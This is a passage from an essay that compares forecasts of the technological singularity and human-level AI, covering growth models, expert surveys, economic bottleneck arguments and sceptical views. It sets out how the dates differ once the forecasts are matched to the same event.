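In 2000, Robin Hanson offered a different account of the same history, modelling two million years of world output as a series of exponential growth modes that he called hunting, farming and industry. As Roodman describes it, all of the modes were present from the beginning, but the faster ones started so small that they took a long time to become visible. The growth rate therefore stays nearly constant for long periods and jumps when a faster mode overtakes a slower one.

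Hanson's sum of exponentials fits the Industrial Revolution better than a smooth hyperbola does, and it explains how growth could have been steady since then. Output in this model never becomes infinite. Hanson estimated that each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. If growth became a hundred times as fast as it has been recently, the doubling time would fall from 19 years to about 69 days.

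This pattern gives a rough date for the next transition. Output was $741 billion in 1820 and about 99 times as large in 2019. If industry multiplies output by 300 before the next mode takes over, output would have to triple from its 2019 level, which would take until about 2049 at the recent growth rate. A factor of 200 puts the change in 2038, and a factor of 500 puts it in 2063. A different starting year for industry would move all three dates. The pattern also rests on only two earlier transitions, so it is much better evidence that growth can jump than of when the next jump will come.

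Roodman notes that Hanson's approach would still produce a singularity if the series of growth modes never ended. If each mode multiplied output by 300 and ran a hundred times as fast as the last, the mode after industry would last about 19 months, the next less than a week, and all later modes together less than two hours. The singularity would therefore come about 19 months after the industrial mode ended. But Hanson predicted only the next jump, and physical limits could stop the series at any stage.

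### Why 2047 does not confirm 2045

Roodman's median of 2047 is only two years after Kurzweil's date, but the two forecasts are based on different quantities. Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing and chose a threshold of a billion times the power of all human brains. Roodman's equation, which does not include computing or a chosen threshold, describes the total value of goods and services, and 2047 is the year in which that total becomes infinite.

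How close the dates are also depends on choices made in each forecast. Using the observed growth rate moves the date in Roodman's model to 2069, and Kurzweil's figures for computing give dates between about 2050 and 2062. A prediction of 2035 or 2060 would have agreed just as well with an interval from 2031 to 2063. Even on Roodman's curve, someone might reasonably place the singularity earlier, because growth passes 30 per cent a year in 2041, about six years before the blow-up, and many people might already find that too fast to follow.

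Hyperbolic forecasts tend to fall in the twenty-first century for a simpler reason. The exponents (b) fitted to population and output are mostly between 0.5 and 1, and modern growth rates (g) are mostly between 2 and 4 per cent. The 1/(b·g) rule then gives a wait of 25 to 100 years, whatever eventually causes the change. The forecasters also share much of their data. Johansen and Sornette got their output series from Hanson, and both studies relied on data from the economist Brad DeLong. Several dates near the middle of the century therefore support Kurzweil less than the same number of independent forecasts would.

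## The case for later dates, or for no singularity

Experts in large surveys expect human-level AI in the 2040s or later, well after the dates that people at AI companies give. Many economists think that very capable AI would raise growth only slowly, because the work it couldn't do would hold back the rest. Most of these arguments support a later singularity rather than none at all.

### What surveyed experts expect

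The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists), members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

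The 2050 date is conditional, and the unconditional date is later. The experts' conditional chances were 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each by 80 per cent gives 20, 40 and 60 per cent, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

The panellists also had to predict whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel might not agree until some years after the technology exists.

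The institute separately asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Experts gave the top level, comparable to the rise of humans, an 11 per cent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought an effect like electricity's, two levels below the top, was most likely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

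The latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, published in September 2026, gives a median forecast of 2042 for human-level AI. But the researchers answered in December 2024, before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later models in METR's January table.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should take 69 years longer. People can therefore cite the same survey to support either an early or a late date.

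### The panel's record on benchmarks

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The spring survey is another example. When it opened, the longest 80 per cent time horizon of any AI model was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had happened within three weeks.

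Experts also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at this reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings above the May figure. Even at the slowest of METR's trends, one doubling every 196 days, AI would reach it in early 2027.

Earlier forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which would be 14 years before that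 deadline if the proof holds.

The panel's date for AGI is therefore probably somewhat late, but it is hard to say by how much. Like METR's tasks, most benchmarks are easier to score than real jobs, so forecasters could underestimate AI's test results and still be right that automating jobs will take much longer.

### Tasks that hold back output

Economists have a more specific reason to expect a delay. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. They call the slowest tasks "weak links", because these limit total output however much the others improve. A simple version of their formula is

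Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume that σ is below 1. If it is 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

An infinite amount of one task then removes only one term from the sum. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and machines start doing some of them in unlimited quantities:

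| Tasks automated | Output if workers stay in the same jobs | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.1 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
| 5 of 10 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9 of 10 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 10 of 10 | no limit | no limit |

Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so by the same formula an infinite supply would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer. In the published version of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth.

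In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. In their extreme case, the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, and income becomes infinite in about 2060, still about 15 years after Kurzweil's date.

These preliminary numbers depend on knowing which tasks firms automated in each past year. Jones and Tonetti got that information from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call it a "heroic measurement". The main dispute is how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's reply to Jones, notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he expects automation to happen earlier.

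### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked at economic data for early signs of a singularity, by which he means a sharp, lasting acceleration of economic growth. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* came out as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a model in which information technology can replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25. Capital then earns a growing share of income as it improves. In the simulation, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. This adds about 3.3 per cent a year to output when capital earns a third of all income and 9 per cent when it earns nine-tenths, and investing the extra output adds more. Growth therefore accelerates even though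 the pace of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with the data. Productivity growth should be speeding up, but *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, notes that it was slowing. Capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 per cent, but it was far from that. The other predictions concern wages, the price and quantity of capital, and information technology's share of capital. Hanson reports that four of the six estimates had the opposite sign to the one predicted. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which according to the forum summary means not before 2100.

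The tests are good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun by then, but weaker evidence about the 2030s or 2040s. Nordhaus's data end before companies began to use language models widely. If the last few tasks to be automated matter most, as Jones and Tonetti argue, national statistics would show few signs of an explosion until shortly before it happened. An explosion of AI software could also begin inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looked normal.

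### Demand for computing

Cheaper computing might also change little because people don't want much more of it. The economist John Quiggin made this argument in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and reprinted it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026).

Quiggin imagines two futures in which computing gets a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. In one, computers do mostly what they do now, very fast and almost for free. Their contribution to growth then fades, because making something cheaper matters little once people spend almost nothing on it. In the other, digital technology takes over more and more of the economy, and each new industry starts to improve as fast as computing does. His example is communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

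Which future comes about depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If computing takes 4 per cent of all spending and its price halves ten times, its share rises to 16 per cent with an elasticity of 1.2 but falls to 1 per cent with an elasticity of 0.8. The share stays the same only if the elasticity is exactly 1, so Quiggin calls steady growth a "knife-edge". In 2005 he thought the true figure was slightly above 1.

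Recent spending on AI chips looks like a much stronger response to falling prices. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips sold in 2025 had three times the total computing power of those sold the year before, while performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year. If falling prices caused all of this growth, the elasticity of demand would be more than 2.5. But companies bought many of the chips because they expected future customers, and AI also became more useful, which raises demand at any price.

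In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, from 29 November 2026, Quiggin asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. If it doesn't, he expects AI to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. Investors would lose most of their money, and data centre construction would stop. He finds this "a bit more plausible" at the moment, citing signs that spending on AI use has levelled off, but adds that nobody can tell for sure. Such a crash would push back the date in any forecast that needs computing power to keep growing, though AI companies could still use their existing chips to improve their software.

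### If AI can do every task

One reply to Jones is that AI able to do all the tasks would leave no weak link. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in their model growth explodes when AI and machines take over the last tasks. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that growth explodes even in a standard textbook model if capital replaces labour. Normally, each machine added to a fixed number of workers brings a smaller gain than the last. If machines also do the workers' jobs, adding machines in effect adds workers too, so the gains no longer have to shrink.

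Moll and Imas still consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. A reasonable baseline, they think, is 4 or 5 per cent, which would already double output in about 15 years. Growth of 16.6 per cent would multiply it by ten. For growth above 10 per cent, they argue, five things have to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
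- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates, rather than on scarce materials or on services they want from a person.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

The condition about spending is the best answer to the claim that full automation removes every bottleneck. An AI therapist may be as good as a human one, but if customers insist on a human, therapy remains a bottleneck. Land and energy can also run short, however capable AI is. These limits matter much less to AI research, where the customer is the AI company itself and no one needs the researcher to be human.

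Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. They have bet only that annual growth in US output per person will stay below 15 per cent through 2033, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Their argument therefore supports a late date for an economic singularity but is compatible with superhuman AI arriving within a few years.

### Doubts about the technology

Other sceptics doubt that present methods will produce human-level AI at all. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models cannot lead to it. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn about the physical world, so AI needs a different kind of model that learns how the world behaves and can plan in it. His argument does not imply a date, because the delay would depend on how long researchers take to find such a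 model, and many are already looking.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that none of several definitions of the singularity has been met. For example, people can still switch AI systems off, and employers who cut jobs because of AI have quietly rehired people. He is right that businesses still need people for much of this work, but this evidence about 2026 is consistent with all but the earliest forecasts.

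AI's results in mathematics count against the strongest versions of these doubts. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how quickly AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. But mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so success there is weak evidence that AI can learn how the physical world behaves. The same article mentions Ramez Naam's objection that AI research has diminishing returns.

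Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that spending on reinforcement learning can't keep rising so quickly, which is also the premise behind the expected slowdown in time horizons, and he extends the argument to the computing power that lets models think longer. He doesn't expect the methods themselves to fail. His forecast is the easiest of the three to test, because a slowdown should be visible by 2028.

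Progress in computer chips may slow as well. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) argues that Moore's law is slowing, using a new database of processors with data on transistors per chip up to 2025. He still sees room for better performance through changes elsewhere in computer design. The transistor data cover general-purpose processors. The price of computation on AI chips has kept falling, but more slowly than Kurzweil's 2045 date requires.

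### Is the date always twenty years away?

Quiggin's October post is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". For decades, people have said both are twenty years away. Some early predictions by AI researchers failed badly. In the early 1960s, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Pentagon that building a machine with human-level intelligence would take only a decade, according to Hot Air's *When is the Singularity?* (2016).

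In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern was much the same for experts, non-experts, and predictions that had already failed. This is good evidence that forecasters have tended to choose dates near enough to be interesting but too far away to be checked soon.

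A forecast that stays twenty years away can still be reasonable. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing new, will always have a median twenty years ahead. The same forecaster should expect a one in eight chance of waiting at least sixty years. The complaint that the date keeps receding is therefore a good reason to distrust the dates, but it gives little reason to think the event will never come.

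Surveys do not fit the complaint very well:

| Survey | When people answered | Median for human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27 to 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* used different questions and a different mix of people, so the later date in 2016 may not reflect a change of mind. AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys asked nearly identical questions. Between 2016 and 2024, the date moved 19 years earlier, whereas a date that stayed a fixed distance away would have moved eight years later. Most of the change came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

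Superforecasters have also moved towards earlier dates. In the 2022 tournament they gave about a 20 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The 2026 panel's answers imply a chance above 40 per cent, although on a different definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, but considered none especially reliable. Groups that follow the same news and read each other's forecasts may also move together without much independent evidence.

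On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the expected date of AGI has moved both earlier and later. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*, an automated summary that may contain errors, says the forecast fell from 50 years away to 5 after 2020. In January 2026 it gave Metaculus's median as November 2027. In late July, Metaculus's own question list gave August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a harder version. If the January median was for the "weakly general" question, as it probably was, the forecast slipped by nine months in about six months, and the expected wait grew from 22 months to 25.

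## How far the dates conflict once they refer to the same event

Forecasts whose dates have not yet passed range from 2027 to the end of the century, but they refer to different events. Comparing forecasts of the same event removes most of the conflict between Kurzweil and Vinge. It removes much less of the conflict between the AI Futures Project and the experts in large surveys, and their dates for similar milestones still differ by two decades or more.

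In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists six things that an AI "timeline" might refer to. They include the first system with a particular ability, the point at which AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Someone could consistently expect the first of these in 2027 and the last in 2040.

### The events in order of difficulty

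The easiest milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that an AI company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher must replace the scientists too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts that second milestone roughly at the point where a company would do better relying "solely on automated AI researchers" than employing the world's best human scientists without AI.

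That update came out on 10 November 2026 and replaces the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. All its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave one a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Their main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence for 2027 could be much weaker than it looks.

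Of the events being forecast, human-level AI on cognitive work has the most definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercial system to beat 90th-percentile professionals on 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation". Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard with "top-expert-dominating AI", which must be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

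Metaculus uses lists of tests instead. Its "weakly general" system has to pass a Turing test, do well on school-level mathematics and learn an old Atari game, among other things. In its harder question, about the "first general AI system", the system must also pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Neither list tests whether the system can do a person's job.

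The AI Impacts survey asks when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work, so it is a harder test to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The survey also asks about full automation of labour, which requires that machines "could be built" to do any job better and more cheaply than people.

Explosive economic growth has no agreed threshold. Moll and Imas discuss growth above 10 per cent a year, while others require 30 per cent or a doubling of output within four years. Kurzweil's singularity comes last, whether it is defined by the billionfold expansion in his 2005 book or the millionfold one in his 2024 book.

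The later events need not happen in this order. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Rapid growth would then come well before full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links, by contrast, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

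The main forecasts still open are:

| Event | Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear whether they allow for deliberate slowdowns |
| Automated coder | Halstead, in the update by Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | 60 per cent by January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
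| AI builds its successor unaided | Clark | May 2026 | About 60 per cent by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| 99 per cent of AI research automated | Kwa | 2026 | Median of 2032 | Computing power keeps growing |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
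| First general AI system | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Machine passes the Turing test | Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | None stated |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware keeps improving |
| AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100, and most of the panel agrees that it has |
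| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Median of 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| All occupations automatable | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Median of 2098 | Science continues undisrupted |
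| Growth of 15 per cent a year | Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | 2030 | A scenario, not a forecast |
| World output starts to double in four years | Converted from Roodman's model | 2020 | About 2034 | Output returns to its long-run curve |
| World output becomes infinite | Roodman | 2020 | Median of 2047, range of 2031 to 2063 | The same |
| Income becomes infinite | Jones and Tonetti | 2026 | About 2060 | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
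| Population and stock prices reach a singularity | Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | 2052, give or take ten years | The fitted curves continue |
| Billionfold expansion | Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Computing keeps getting cheaper, faster and faster |
| Millionfold expansion | Kurzweil | 2024 | 2045 | People connect their brains to computers |

### Kurzweil and Vinge

Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates for the singularity, 2045 and 2030, are fifteen years apart, but their dates for machines overtaking human intelligence are only about a year apart. Vinge's 2030 refers to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he considered the essence of the singularity. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that machines would "match the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century and then "soar past it". His date for a machine that passes the Turing test is 2029.

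The match is not exact, because a machine that equals people does not yet surpass them. But in Kurzweil's account the difference is small, because he expects such machines to have advantages over people from the start, such as sharing what they know at electronic speed.

The two dates also mean different things. Kurzweil expects the event in 2029, while Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. If Vinge thought every year in that range equally likely, he expected superhuman intelligence around 2017 or 2018, more than a decade before Kurzweil did. Most of Vinge's range has passed without it, and the two forecasts overlap only in the years that remain.

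Vinge and Kurzweil mainly disagree about how long the rest of the transition will take once superhuman intelligence exists. Vinge expected it to take months or less, whereas Kurzweil allows sixteen years. If the singularity is the creation of superhuman intelligence, as Vinge defines it, Kurzweil also predicts it for around 2030. If it is the point where unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress, as Kurzweil defines it, Vinge's fast transition also puts it in about 2030, fifteen years before Kurzweil's date.

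Events in the early 2030s could therefore distinguish between the two forecasts. If a machine surpasses people in 2029 and scientists can still follow new technology in 2032, Vinge's forecast of a fast transition would be wrong, but Kurzweil's schedule would still be possible. So would the slow transition that Vinge described in 2003, which could last for decades and end after 2045.

Many AI researchers disagree at a similar point. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics, and eventually at developing AI without help. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five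 people can't represent the whole field, but the interviews suggest that researchers can agree about a milestone and still differ widely on how soon they expect a singularity.

### How wording moves a date

The puzzling gap between AI Impacts' answers about tasks and about occupations has narrowed since 2022, but it is still large:

| Year of survey | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable | Gap |
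|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest figures, which AI Impacts published in September. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions contribute. Slow adoption can't explain it, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what firms will use them for. Respondents may read "every task" as an abstract level of ability, while "any occupation" may make them think of the jobs they find hardest to imagine a machine doing.

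The answers about occupations are also much less stable. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, their median moved 66 years earlier, while the median for tasks moved 18 years earlier. Treating 2098 as a considered forecast for full automation would be unwise. The gap between the two dates should also make people less confident in 2042, since nobody has shown which question gives the better answer.

Even a single milestone gets different dates depending on how the survey asks for them. AI Impacts asks some participants for the year in which a milestone will have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares the answers from 2023 for machines that beat people at every task:

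- Asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent, the median participant said in 20 years, or about 2043.
- Asked for the chance within 20 years, the median participant said 30 per cent. The median reached 50 per cent only for the question about 40 years, or about 2063.

The wording alone accounts for a difference of about twenty years. AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers, so its published median depends partly on how many people received each version of the question.

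Adamczewski also combines the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Using the combined date avoids picking whichever question suits an argument, and he found that people had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely. But it averages two contradictory answers, so 2073 may not be what any particular researcher believes.

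The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording. One of its questions asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer for 2030 was 23 per cent. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario and later corrected it. The two figures can differ a lot. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge it rapid by mistake, would answer 23 per cent while giving the rapid scenario no chance.

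### From a blow-up date to transformative AI

Roodman's median curve reaches infinite output in 2047, but growth becomes extraordinary years earlier, so his date needs converting before it can be compared with a date for transformative AI.

*How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in defining transformative AI as software that causes a "tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" if people use it wherever it is profitable. Cotra adds that the economy would then more than double within four years. The post uses ruler measurements of Roodman's median path, on which output doubles between 2037 and 2040, to date transformative AI to about 2037.

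The hyperbolic law gives a more exact answer. When τ years remain until the blow-up, output is proportional to τ^(−1/b). It doubles over the next four years when

(τ/(τ − 4))^(1/b) = 2

which gives

τ = 4 × 2^b/(2^b − 1)

With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the four-year doubling starts 12.6 years (τ) before the blow-up, so a blow-up in 2047 means it starts in 2034. The ruler gave a later date because it measured a three-year doubling, which starts in the middle of 2037, about 9.5 years before the blow-up.

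The two parts of Cotra's definition give different dates on Roodman's curve. If normal growth is 3 per cent, her tenfold acceleration means 30 per cent growth, which the curve reaches in 2041, about seven years after it reaches her four-year doubling.

The conversion does not make the original date more reliable. The lead depends only on b, so an error in the blow-up date moves the date for transformative AI by the same amount. With the observed growth rate from 2000 to 2019, the blow-up comes in 2069 and the four-year doubling starts in 2056. The early end of Roodman's range is 2031. Subtracting 12.6 years puts the start of the four-year doubling in 2018, but no such doubling began then. Output could still become infinite in 2031 in his model, but only if random shocks made growth jump.

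The post's author advises against using the model to predict transformative AI. Growth has been slower than the model predicted since about 1970, and the singularity date it gives has moved later in recent decades. He suggests a median well after 2037 and a much wider range. Roodman's equation also does not include AI, so the converted date is only the year when growth would have to look as if transformative AI had arrived.

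### Disagreements that remain

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree by more than their dates suggest, because the panel's later date is for an easier test. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's experts give a median date of 2050 for AI beating strong professionals, assuming this happens by 2100. Without that assumption, their median is in the late 2050s.

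Some of this gap comes from differences between the questions. The panel has to agree that AGI exists, which might take a few years, and the institute's test requires a commercial product. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Even if governments delayed superintelligence until 2040, as the project wants, the experts' conditional median would still be ten years after that. The experts also answered before METR's report on Anthropic, but that can't explain much of the gap either, because in April Kokotajlo already expected an automated coder in 2028 and superintelligence about a year after the coder.

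Definitions can't explain why the two expert surveys differ. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed give 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a later date for an easier milestone, which excludes physical work and lets AI cost five times as much as a person. The surveys asked different people. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, according to Portfolio. The institute's panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

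Researchers who answer the same question disagree almost as widely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, participants estimated the chance that machines would beat people at every task within 40 years. The median was 50 per cent, but 15 per cent of answers were 10 per cent or lower, and another 15 per cent were 95 per cent or higher. A median date in the middle of the century can therefore combine the views of some researchers who expect human-level AI soon and others who hardly expect it at all.

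People disagree even about whether some milestones have already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 4 per cent thought it impossible. The sample is small, and part of the disagreement may still be about what counts as AGI, because "a wide range" is open to interpretation.

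The public and AI company staff also differ when the event is the same. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Staff know more about current systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own work by 2030, compared with only 5 per cent of US workers. These answers are harder to compare because they are about different jobs, so a programmer who expected this and a nurse who didn't could both be right.

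People who follow AI most closely sometimes disagree much less about the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of one in 2027 above 50 per cent, and Zvi puts it somewhat below. He would still be surprised if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the evidence behind such early dates. He argues that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is much messier. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

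If Naam is right about real work, an automated coder is further away than the benchmarks suggest, whatever definition the forecaster uses. But his data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, whereas METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns Anthropic, so both could be accurate. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's. Comparable figures from Anthropic would help settle whether its researchers are getting much more from AI or whether Naam and METR are measuring different things.

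## How long the step from human-level AI to a singularity would take

The AI Futures forecasters expected superintelligence one or two years after an automated coder, which is much closer to Vinge's few months than to Kurzweil's sixteen years. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the study behind the scenario's final stage, also predicted vast improvements within months or years, mainly because AI would learn to use existing chips more efficiently.

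Kurzweil derives his interval from the price of computing, and his date doesn't depend on AI doing any research. The shorter estimates assume that AI systems will do research that improves their own software, so that the same chips can run more of them, or better ones. How long this takes depends mostly on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research done so far makes software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient.

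Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Divide the process into rounds that each double the cumulative effort, so each round takes twice as much work as the last. If the first round takes a year and the better software comes into use at the end of each round, the next three go like this:

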